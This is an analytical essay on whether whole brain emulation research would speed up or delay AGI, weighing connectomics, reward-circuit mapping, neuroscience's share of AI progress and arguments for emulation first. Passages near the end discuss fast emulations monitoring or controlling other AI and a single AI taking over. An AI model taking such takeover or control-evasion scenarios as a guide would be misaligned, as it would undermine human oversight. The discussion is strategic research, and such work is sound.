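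The same commenter pointed out that researchers can already read every activation inside a language model, and this has not given them a theory of intelligence. A complete recording of a brain might not provide one either. But developers have improved language models enormously without such a theory, by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked, and they could do the same with emulated pieces of brain.

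The author's best argument starts from the fact that many supporters want an emulation because they expect it to do something important that the AI companies' systems can't. If they are right, researchers will have put at least part of that ability into a computer some time before the emulation is complete, and the companies will want it. If they are wrong, the emulation offers no such advantage.

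This argument is hard to answer for someone like Koene, who values emulation research as a source of ideas in case scaling stalls. It is much weaker against people who want emulations to live longer, or because they trust human values more than artificial ones, since neither benefit requires an ability that AI lacks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also casts doubt on the demand for emulated parts. It says that even "distilled" emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

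The record so far does not settle whether partial emulations would speed up AI. The essay tentatively says that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood. Another possible explanation is that engineers find their own solutions faster, as they did with temporal difference learning. The flow of ideas could increase sharply as brain research improves if limited understanding is the cause, but it may stay small if engineers are faster.

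AI that borrows nothing from the brain is advancing quickly, which is another reason to doubt that partial emulations would speed up AI. One commenter who follows emulation as a possible way to revive preserved brains expects it to contribute little to AI for this reason. Emulation research can bring AGI sooner only if it produces useful results before AGI arrives.

### Keeping the results secret

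The essay's author considers it implausible that a single rich project would keep many years of research secret until the emulation was running, though this is possible in principle. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them. Even the news that a method works can help competitors by showing them that it is worth trying.

Researchers in the field currently make little effort to keep their work secret. In 2026 they openly released MaleCNS, a wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system with about 166,700 neurons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that developers quickly connected models based on the map to other software and had them play *Doom* and *Minecraft*, parallel park and trade Bitcoin. This is good evidence that people will start using a published connectome within weeks or months. But the demonstrations provide little evidence that a connectome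 improves AI because, as with Eon's fly, the links that programmers add may produce most of the behavior.

AI companies are also involved in the research. Google developed the tracing tool PATHFINDER, and its parent company's venture arm has invested in Flourish, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026).

Many emulation researchers would see spillover into AI as a benefit. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, describes emulations as a tool for discovering evolution's computational solutions so that people can "deploy them elsewhere". He initially hoped that emulation would reduce the risks from advanced AI, but is now less sure. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* proposes emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, probably for a few hundred million dollars or less. One aim is to find out which brain structures are essential, which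 designers of brain-inspired AI would also want to know.

### What a connectome would reveal

Byrnes accepts the essay's main claim about projects that aim at a full human emulation. If someone told him only that they planned to do emulation research, he would guess, without much confidence, that it would do more harm than good. But he makes an exception for connectomics, which he has supported since 2023.

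His case depends on dividing the brain into two kinds of region. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives, including social ones. In machine learning terms, the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the reward, and the other regions learn how to get it.

A map of the cortex would mostly record what one animal had learned. Byrnes compares it to the parameters of a trained AI model, which give only indirect evidence about the training process. Researchers who want to understand how the cortex learns can already use tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, a map of one cubic millimetre of it, and atlases of which genes are active in each cell type. Because the cortex's structure repeats, a small laboratory can study one patch in great detail on an ordinary grant. Byrnes therefore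 expects a whole-brain map to help researchers only slightly in working out the cortex's algorithm.

Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function. He estimates that graduate students in a few specialist laboratories characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first by showing what connects to what, though it would not identify which cells produce compassion.

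Byrnes thinks that knowing how the brain calculates its rewards would do almost nothing to speed up AGI. Developers can build a powerful learning system without this knowledge, and he observes that most of them ignore the subject. Because they don't need the knowledge, it won't emerge by itself on the way to AGI. He wants people to work it out beforehand, so that anyone who builds a brain-like AGI can give it something like human kindness.

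This argument has two weak points. Snapshots can reveal a good deal about learning if researchers compare many of them, for example from animals of different ages or with different training. Cheaper scanning would make such comparisons affordable across the whole brain, and they might show how signals from one region guide learning in another, which small patches can't. The claim about rewards may also be too strong. The circuits for curiosity might help developers who struggle to reward AI for open-ended work, though the circuits for parental care probably would not.

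### Where Byrnes and the essay's author disagree

The author and Byrnes discussed connectomics at length in the comments on the essay. The author is unsure whether connectomics alone would speed up AI. But a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and publishing it would probably make it easier for someone to build a partial emulation of a mouse. Byrnes replied that most of the information the author feared had been available for a long time. He also thought that what an animal knows matters less than how it works out something new.

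Byrnes and the author also differ on whether research into rewards is worth any risk. Byrnes would accept a small chance of hastening AGI in return for a good chance of learning how to make it safe. The author thinks this research is harmless because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and for the same reason doubts that it can reveal what a very intelligent mind would end up wanting.

Some of the disagreement comes from their different timelines for AGI. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and so puts a high value on the time society could gain by discouraging dangerous research. Byrnes thinks the chance of that long a wait is somewhat below half. He hopes for a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if funding is short. They dropped the subject without agreeing.

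If AGI arrives around 2030, as many forecasters now expect, a human connectome would come too late to cause the harm the author fears or bring most of the benefit Byrnes hopes for. Their argument would then apply mainly to work on smaller brains that could finish within a few years.

### A plan to map reward circuits

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* is a detailed plan for such work. It asks the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the entire brains of five small mammals. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, and Payne leads E11 Bio, whose tracing technology the project would use, so both have an interest in its funding. Byrnes says he played some role in the proposal and that a White House document on research priorities cited it.

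The five animals would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in large cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the animals' reward circuits for differences that might explain these social behaviours. But with only one vole and one shrew, they could not easily tell whether a difference was typical of the species or peculiar to the individual.

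Marblestone and Payne argue that AI developers now train models' outward behaviour with crude signals, such as human raters' approval, and may leave hidden goals unchanged. Mammals have several reward systems that compete with and restrain one another. A map of these systems could serve as a reference design for AI that cooperates reliably. They do not explain how to turn a wiring diagram into a reward for training a language model, which may be the hardest step.

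The budget is $30 million per brain, less than a third of Schons's estimate for a mouse. The first complete mouse map would be ready by the end of the second year. In the third year the project would release an online viewer that any AI laboratory could search, and in the fourth it would hold a public event where researchers would look for useful circuits. If the project were funded at the start of 2027, that event would take place in 2030, which is also Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system.

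Marblestone and Payne also want some of the spillover, and suggest that the maps could guide the design of energy-efficient chips and that the project could train students in brain-inspired AI engineering. In the project's last year, government agencies would meet to plan medical uses and "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs". If Byrnes is right about the cortex, this would have little effect on when AGI arrives. A more cautious version of the project could publish only the hypothalamus, the brainstem and their connections, but this would give up much of the medical value and the openness that the project offers in return for public money.

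### Technologies that favour emulation

Some research might also speed up both emulation and brain-inspired AI but help emulation more. In 2017, Eth looked for technologies that would do this. He argued that emulation, unlike brain-inspired AI, would probably require nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record inside a living brain at a resolution finer than a single cell.

Eth favors the probes because, he argues, much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses. He thinks researchers would have to observe this on a large scale in living tissue before they could build an accurate model. Brain-inspired AI could do without such detail. Better probes should therefore improve emulation's chances relative to brain-inspired AI, whereas better hardware helps every route.

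But a technology can favour emulation and still bring AGI forward. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machine learning never produces AGI, brain-inspired AI is due in 2055, probes are due in 2070, and emulation will take ten years after the probes arrive. Extra funding then brings the probes forward to 2050, and emulation from 2080 to 2060. Eth acknowledges that probes would also help neuroscience in general, so brain-inspired AI might move to 2052. Emulation would then be eight years behind instead of 25, and if the dates were uncertain it would have a better chance of coming first. But the first AGI would be expected three years sooner.

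Current research relies mostly on scanning dead tissue. If Eth is right that this can't produce an emulation, the work may still teach people enough to build brain-inspired AI, the outcome Bostrom feared.

Byrnes sees a better use for scans of dead tissue, which is to have complete human connectomes ready before anyone understands the cortex's algorithm. Discovering the algorithm would then bring both brain-like AGI and emulation close. He still expects brain-like AGI to arrive first, but perhaps by only a few years. However, he hopes for a human connectome in about 2040, which leaves plenty of time for someone at Flourish or elsewhere to find the algorithm first.

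### Comparing kinds of research

These writers agree more about particular kinds of research than about emulation as a whole. Byrnes and the essay's author both expect the greatest effect from learning how the cortex changes itself, and neither expects much from faster microscopes alone. They have said least about tracing software, although it makes every larger map cheaper. The table compares the effects they and others have claimed, assuming the results arrive before AGI.

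| Research | Claimed effect on AGI's date | Who claims it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning dead tissue | Slightly sooner at most | Byrnes | Comparing many brains might reveal how they learn |
| Probes in living brains | Helps emulation more than brain-inspired AI, with no overall date given | Eth | Probes could reveal the learning algorithm too |
| Tracing neurons | Slightly sooner at most, as part of connectomics | Byrnes | Published maps could make partial emulations easier to build |
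| Neuron models | Sooner, if accurate over long periods | The essay's author | A copied neuron may be useless without the algorithm |
| Plasticity rules | Sooner, probably by more than the other kinds | Byrnes and the essay's author | Engineers may find equivalent rules first |
| Reward circuits | Almost none | Byrnes | Marblestone and Payne also hope for brain-inspired technology |

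## How large the speed-up would be

How much emulation research could hasten AGI depends on how much AI developers take from neuroscience, and the best evidence is how much they have taken so far. Two reviews disagree about this history. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that key ideas in both deep learning and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) came from neuroscience, and that AI would need more such ideas. Gershman (2024) replies in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that AI researchers were only loosely inspired by the brain, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

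Hassabis and his co-authors all worked at DeepMind, which was founded on the belief that building intelligent machines and understanding the brain are a single project. Gershman studies the brain at Harvard, so his scepticism goes against the interests of his own field.

Nobody disputes that early AI drew on brain research. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed a way for such networks to learn. Nearly all current AI descends from this work. But we can infer little from it about what another $100 million of brain research would add now, so the later cases matter more.

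### What machine learning took from the brain

The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was a convolutional neural network, which slides the same small filter over every part of an image. The design goes back to 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings of cells in the visual cortex that respond to light in particular places. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version to read handwritten digits.

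Gershman points out that the most useful feature of these networks, using the same filter everywhere, contradicts the recordings. Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied in shape, and their sizes ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. By sharing one filter five pixels square across 576 positions, a network has to learn only 25 weights instead of the 14,400 it would need with a separate filter at each position.

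Neuroscience still seems to have made a real contribution here, because Fukushima started from the biology. But 21 years passed between the recordings and Fukushima's network, and another 32 before the 2012 contest. With similar delays, a discovery made today would, on most current forecasts, come far too late to affect the first AGI.

Temporal difference learning is harder to credit. When a program moves from situation s to situation s′, it corrects V(s), the reward it expected from s:

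V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward it has just received, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Hassabis and colleagues connect this rule to experiments on animals. An animal that has learned that a bell predicts food will also learn to respond to a light that predicts the bell, even if the light never comes directly before food. The formula accounts for this because the light gains value from the bell.

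Gershman compares two works, from 1981 and 1990, by Sutton and Barto, the inventors of temporal difference learning. Both drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the later one used the algorithm. Gershman argues that if the data had been a strong source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would probably have found the algorithm in 1981. They first had to work out the engineering problem. This argument isn't conclusive, because people can take years to see what their data imply.

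The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because a project that scans brains and models neurons would not have produced the experiments. They were about behaviour, and Hassabis and colleagues count them as neuroscience only because they define the field to include psychology.

Experience replay's reputation as an idea borrowed from neuroscience is stronger than its history supports. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned to play Atari video games partly by storing past moments of play and training on random samples of them, which kept runs of similar frames from distorting what it learned. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called the method "neurobiologically inspired". Hassabis and colleagues trace it directly to theories that the hippocampus replays recent experiences and the cortex gradually absorbs them. One of them, Matthew Botvinick, has also said that research on replay at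 MIT's Picower Institute directly influenced the design of algorithms.

The dates don't fit that account very well. Lin presented experience replay as a way to speed up reinforcement learning in 1992, in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. The earliest theory and recordings of replay that Hassabis and colleagues cite are from 1995 and 1996, so they can't have prompted the invention, though they may have persuaded DeepMind to revive it.

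"Attention" is the most misleading of these names. Some image-recognition programs look at one region of a picture at a time, much as people move their eyes, and Hassabis and colleagues reasonably trace these programs to research on vision. Attention in language models works differently. The model computes two lists of numbers for every word, a "query" q and a "key" k. The product q·k of one word's query and another's key determines how much the first word draws on the second. A passage of 1,000 words can involve a million of these products.

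The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that attention in machine learning has little to do with what neuroscientists call attention. It also multiplies two patterns of activity, which would be awkward to do with real neurons. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reviews both fields and finds the relationship between them "not always clear".

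A less famous example is closer to what emulation researchers would study. Imaging of living brains showed that some synapses grow during learning and then become harder to change, which protects what the animal has learned. These findings helped to inspire elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for training a network on a new task without erasing an old one. It adds a penalty to the network's error on the new task:

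penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. This rule was a quick spillover from research on plasticity, since the imaging studies date from 2009 to 2015. But it did not solve continual learning, which is still a weakness of language models.

Both reviews say that if engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, developers have a reason to keep working on it. A list of inventions would miss this benefit. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly argues in *Inspired, but not mimicking* that neuroscience mostly suggests what to try, and that the gain from turning its findings directly into algorithms is "often marginal". Good suggestions could still save years. DeepMind's use of replay may be an example, but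 nobody knows how long the company would have taken without it.

### Transformers, optimizers and scaling laws

Most of the recent progress in training language models has no clear connection to the brain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated the results to larger models.

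They could account for a 3,360-fold gain. A factor of about 352 came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Another factor of 3.7 came from a better scaling law, a formula for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Because these gains multiply, logarithms give their shares:

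log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72%

log 3.7 / log 3,360 ≈ 16%

Most other changes were small. Better optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, gave less than a twofold gain.

The scaling law came from measuring how models improve as they grow. Transformers made AI less like the brain, because they dropped the looping connections that brains have and that earlier language networks had copied. Neuroscience's share of the whole gain would be about 7% if it were given a tenth of the credit for transformers, on account of earlier work on attention, and close to zero if it were given none.

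The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, where research on animals had more influence, and the invention of neural networks themselves. The second omission is reasonable for a forecast of the next few years, because neural networks already exist.

People who want AI to learn more from the brain accept that AI and neuroscience have drifted apart. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls them "only loosely interconnected". It argues that neuroscience could help AI to act in the physical world, learn more robustly and use less energy and data. On this view, neuroscience's small recent contribution to AI is a missed opportunity. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* goes further, arguing that AGI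 must match human abilities so closely that only a machine structured like a brain could do it. This claim is harder to believe now that transformers do so much professional work.

### The estimate of 0.8 days

Few people have tried to put a number on the speed-up. The most explicit attempt, for an extra $100 million of emulation research, is in an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote the appendices, and they describe their own estimates as rough. The calculation has two factors:

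3% × 7% = 0.21% of a year ≈ 0.8 days

The 3% is neuroscience's share of AI progress. The 7% is the share of one year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would fund, and "relevant" excludes most medical research. Lower and higher values for both factors give a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

The first factor is based partly on a list of 20 advances in AI. The appendix finds a strong influence from neuroscience on two of them (neural networks and convolutional networks), a weak influence on five and none on 13. From this record, it estimates neuroscience's share at about 20% over the whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The essay's most likely value for the future is zero, and the 3% is an average that allows for some chance of a higher value.

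Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the list does not credit neuroscience for dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, although Hassabis and colleagues say the randomness of real neurons inspired it. Reclassifying one or two such cases would not change the total much.

The appendix also compares budgets. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and, by this count, $2–4 billion on relevant neuroscience, or about 2% as much. If neuroscience contributed far more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be foolish not to fund more of it. This argument is weak for basic research, because a published discovery helps a company's competitors as much as the company that paid for it.

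The budget comparison is still a useful check. If neuroscience's share of progress equals its share of spending, the size of the neuroscience budget cancels out, and the saving is $100 million divided by about $150 billion a year, or roughly six hours. The central estimate of 0.8 days therefore already assumes that a dollar of neuroscience contributes about three times as much to AI as a dollar of AI research.

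The length of the timeline cancels out too. Let T be the number of years until AGI, s neuroscience's share of progress, N the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience and I the extra investment. Neuroscience supplies sT years' worth of progress, and the investment pays for I/(NT) of that neuroscience:

saving = sT × I/(NT) = sI/N

With a longer timeline, there is more progress to speed up, but $100 million pays for a smaller share of the neuroscience done before AGI. The total speed-up is therefore 0.8 days whether AGI is five years away or twenty. The essay makes this argument, yet its table labels the result "per year of AI timeline", which would imply 16 days over twenty years. The label would be correct only if someone spent $100 million every year.

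The cancellation no longer holds when AGI is close, because a project needs years to produce results and developers need time to use them. If AGI arrives in 2030, most of what a project starting in 2027 could discover would come too late, so even an estimate of 0.8 days would be too high.

The essay also gives inconsistent figures for the world's annual spending on relevant neuroscience: $0.5 billion in one place, $1–2 billion in another and $2–4 billion in a third. The table below shows how much the choice of figure matters, and includes a $500 million project, about the size of Flourish.

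The last two columns use the essay's alternative model, in which neuroscience contributes through rare breakthroughs. It assumes that neuroscientists have a 20% chance per decade of discovering something fundamental that AI lacks, and that the discovery would save five years. The expected saving is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year per decade, which raises neuroscience's share from 3% to 10%. The essay describes this as generous.

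| Relevant neuroscience per year | $100 million, 3% share | $500 million, 3% share | $100 million, 10% share | $500 million, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 2.2 days | 11 days | 7.3 days | 37 days |
| $1.5 billion | 0.7 days | 3.7 days | 2.4 days | 12 days |
| $4 billion | 0.3 days | 1.4 days | 0.9 days | 4.6 days |

The middle row gives 0.7 days instead of 0.8 because the essay rounds its second factor up to 7%. Every figure assumes that five times the money has five times the effect. Emulation is such a small field that a $500 million project might struggle to hire enough people. But some work is worth little until it is finished, and a larger budget might get it finished.

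### A small chance of a large effect

The money would most likely have no effect on when AGI arrives, with a small chance of bringing it much sooner. The average speed-up of 0.8 days combines these possibilities. If the only possible results were no effect and a speed-up of five years, that average would correspond to about a 1 in 2,400 chance of the five-year speed-up.

The main objection to the estimate is that it treats an emulation project as typical neuroscience research, most of which AI developers never use. A project that worked out how the cortex learns could be thousands of times as valuable to AI as average neuroscience research.

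The objection can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance that a project brings AGI forward by five years, or 60 months, and assume that it otherwise has no effect. The expected saving reaches one month when:

p × 60 = 1, so p = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

Even a 1.7% chance of a major discovery would make the expected effect about 40 times the essay's central estimate. Few people could say with confidence whether a project's chance is 1.7% or 0.04%.

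The breakthrough model shows roughly how hard a 1.7% chance would be to reach. In the model, relevant neuroscience costs $1.5 billion a year, or $15 billion a decade, and a decade of it has a 20% chance of producing the breakthrough. A $100 million project is 0.67% of that spending, so if it were as productive per dollar as the rest of the field, its chance would be about 0.13%. To reach 1.7%, it would have to be about 12 times as productive. A $500 million project would have to be only two and a half times as productive.

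Short timelines make the five-year saving harder to achieve. If a project started in 2027 and made its discovery in 2031, it could save five years only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2036 or later. Under Metaculus' forecast, the chance of that is about 25%, so the project would need about a 7% chance of success in those cases to have a 1.7% chance overall. That is a lot to expect from one $100 million project when better-funded companies are looking for the same ideas, though a stall in scaling would also mean that those companies had not found them. A one-year saving would be possible in more cases, since AGI would only have to arrive in 2032 or later without the project, but the project would need about an 8% chance overall to produce the same expected saving of one month.

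The type of research matters as much as the budget. A team studying plasticity could plausibly beat the average for neuroscience by a factor of 12, but a team mapping reward circuits probably would not. At the average rate, Marblestone and Payne's $150 million project would bring AGI about one day closer, and less if Byrnes is right about reward circuits.

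## Whether emulation could delay AGI

On the central estimate, every $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI about 0.8 days closer through spillover. The research might also delay AGI by drawing money and people away from other AI, or by persuading societies to hold other AI back until emulations are ready.

### Diverting money and people

Emulation research is far too small to slow AI by competing with it for funding. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and probably only tens of millions on emulation. If AI progress were proportional to spending, moving $30 million a year from emulation to AI would speed AI up by 0.02%, or less than two hours a year.

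By the same reasoning, spending $100 million on emulation instead of AI would delay AGI by about six hours. Spillover from the same money would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days, more than three times as much. The delay would outweigh the spillover only if neuroscience contributed less than about 1% of AI progress, which is possible. But the real delay is probably under six hours, because much of the money would come from science budgets or from people who hope to live longer, and would never have gone to AI.

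Counting dollars may understate the effect of losing skilled people, since an AI company might be hurt more by losing a few of its best engineers than by losing $100 million. However, emulation attracts many people who worry about AI, and some of them would otherwise have worked on making it safe. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists participants from MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, and one from OpenAI, among the roughly sixty people who met in Berkeley in May 2024.

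An emulation would also use too few chips to delay AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One emulation would need about 20,000, or 0.05% of them.

### The case for waiting

Deliberately holding back other AI while emulation catches up could cause a much longer delay. This would be a form of differential technology development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

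Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002, when he favored a different order of development. According to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Bostrom then wanted superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers, especially self-replicating nanotechnology. The main exception was that if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading people, nanotechnology might need to come first, since it would make uploading much easier. Nielsen uses Bostrom's paper to show how hard it is to say which technologies are protective.

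The Foresight Institute based its 2023 workshop on the idea that software copied from human brains would share human values simply because of its origin. The organisers said the strategy would work only if AGI was not extremely close, if a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and if doing so did not create other dangers. Forecasts for AGI have since moved earlier, which makes the first two conditions harder to meet.

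Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that the vast majority of people in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon argues that people already understand human psychology, so they could decide whom to scan, and design institutions for emulations, before the technology existed. In Salamon's view, many fast copies of the emulations could later monitor less human-like AI. They could also do more thinking per unit of computing power, and so rely less on brute force when designing that AI.

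Hanson agrees about control. In his blog post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, he reasons that if nobody can prove in advance that an AI is safe, people will have to control it as it runs, which is easier with many fast controllers. He gives this argument little weight, though, because he doubts that a single AI would suddenly take over the world.

Salamon illustrates the value of speed in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. The United States built an atomic bomb about four years before the next country. If an emulation project had a similar lead, and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety.

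Early emulations probably could not run nearly that fast. A detailed brain model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and all its chips have to synchronise after each step. At 100 times human speed, they would have only one microsecond to do this, which is about how long a signal takes to cross the network and return. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. A four-year lead would then give 20 years of thinking time, which is useful but much less impressive.

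Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think the danger depends on computer security, since emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries if people could easily steal computing time.

### Whether a copied mind would be reliable

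A government would have a reason to wait for emulations only if it trusted them more than other AI. Bostrom doubted some of the supposed advantages of emulations, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book. People know much less about how a modified emulation would behave than about how humans do, whereas engineers can design other AI to be easy to understand. Copying someone's values might also require a more exact emulation than copying their ability to do a job, and humans are often not very nice anyway.

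*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is even more sceptical. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think, so a copy with slightly wrong chemistry might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances of being an emulation. The essay also argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into testing the model.

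That last comparison seems a little unfair to emulations. Their operators could record every simulated spike and repeat a test as often as they liked, restarting the same mind from the same moment each time. Salamon proposes using such tests to find people who behave predictably in carefully defined roles, though she accepts that moral objections might prevent it. The same methods would let a dictator keep a copy loyal by restarting it whenever it began to have doubts.

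Even accurate copies of decent people might form an unfamiliar kind of society. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would coordinate very well, which could help them either enforce a halt to dangerous research or win a race to carry it out.

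These doubts weaken the case for waiting but don't refute it. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* says a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it could make itself more intelligent and then prevent a catastrophe from AGI. That would be the most direct way for emulation to delay other AI, but the essay doesn't explain how the emulation would prevent the catastrophe. Making a person much more intelligent is also a far bigger change than a faulty enzyme, so the improved mind might not keep the values that made it worth trusting.

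### Two transitions

If emulation came first, society would have to adjust to emulated people and then, later, to other AI. In a 2011 mailing-list discussion, *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*, Sandberg set out the comparison in four probabilities:

- P₁ is the chance that humanity survives the arrival of other AGI, if that comes first.
- P₂ is the chance that it then survives the arrival of emulation.
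- P₃ is the chance that it survives the arrival of emulation, if that comes first.
- P₄ is the chance that it then survives the arrival of other AGI.

Developing emulation first is safer if P₃ × P₄ is greater than P₁ × P₂. Most of Sandberg's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute thought P₂ would be high, since a well-meaning superintelligence could help people handle emulation. Emulations would do less to raise P₄, because they would add more human thinking but not superintelligence. After a month of analysis, Sandberg found the remaining uncertainty "deeply annoying", but he still favoured speeding up uploading.

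Whether emulation should come first depends on P₁. Suppose, for illustration, that P₂ is 95% and P₃ is 90%. If P₁ is also 90%, P₄ has to exceed 95%, so emulations would have to halve the risk from other AGI to justify the extra transition. If P₁ is only 14%, P₄ has to exceed about 15%, which requires hardly any help from emulations. Participants in a 2011 workshop gave roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if other AI came first, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Someone that pessimistic has a much better reason to want emulation first. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion, and added that the second transition should be less explosive because emulations would already be numerous and fast.

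However, emulation could make AGI safer but also bring it sooner. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state" because emulated researchers could design other AGI faster than biological ones can. Participants in the 2011 workshop used timing as a tiebreaker. They thought that pushing emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, so their best guess was that nobody should speed it up. This is consistent with the 2009 poll, since emulation could be a safer route to AGI even if hurrying it is a bad idea.

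Whether emulated researchers would bring other AGI sooner depends on how their speed compares with their caution. Suppose other AGI needs 40 more years of research at human speed, and that emulations insist on five times as much research to make it safe, or 200 years at human speed. If they worked at five times human speed, they would finish in 40 calendar years, so AGI would arrive when it would have without them. At a thousand times human speed, they would finish in about ten weeks. This assumes that thinking speed limits research. If experiments or computing power limited progress instead, faster minds would save less time.

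The number of emulations matters too. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20. At five times human speed, they would do the work of roughly 100 people, which would add little to an industry that employs thousands of researchers, so the first emulations might barely affect other AI progress. They would speed it up greatly once computing was cheap enough to run millions of them, as in Hanson's scenario, where an economy of emulations makes 150 years of AI progress in ten months.

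Emulations could also choose to stop working on AGI. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush to AGI and could take time to think. Another replied that "natural stupidity" might be reason enough to rush, and doubted that a cautious group would win control. If several companies or countries had emulations, each would have a strong incentive to use them for AI research before its rivals did. Emulation therefore seems more likely to speed up AGI than to delay it, unless one cautious group had a long lead or a treaty stopped the research.

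### Building an emulation after AGI

If other AGI comes first, as most forecasters expect, it could speed up emulation. AI could take almost no time to trace and proofread neurons, design better experiments and write faster simulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the remaining physical work would take.

| Step | Estimated time | What limits the speed |
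|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change over time | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulating a mouse and checking its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each error means another scan, which takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Most of these steps have to happen in order. A mouse emulation would test very little until researchers had rules for how its neurons change, and they would want that emulation to work before they destroyed a human brain. The ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. The essay's own estimate is about six months if almost everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than a year.

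AI might shorten the first step by simulating the molecules inside synapses instead of growing neurons. One simulation of a single signalling process in one tiny branch of a neuron took about 2,400 processor-hours to cover ten seconds. A simulation long and complete enough to be useful might currently cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a laboratory measurement. The simulation would reveal more, because it records every moment instead of only the last one. AI could also find much cheaper ways to simulate molecules, but it can't make neurons mature on demand. Researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

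A better scanner is less likely. According to the essay, even a superintelligence probably could not read the necessary petabytes of information from a living brain without damaging it. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in pieces a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and imaging a whole human brain would take millions of years at present speeds.

The estimate looks somewhat optimistic about equipment and testing. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist, and the world currently makes only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The essay assumes that factories could build them during the earlier steps, for around $10 billion. Testing would also take time, because faults in an emulation's learning might not show for months. An emulation running at five times human speed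 would still need ten weeks to live through a year, and a careful team might emulate a monkey first.

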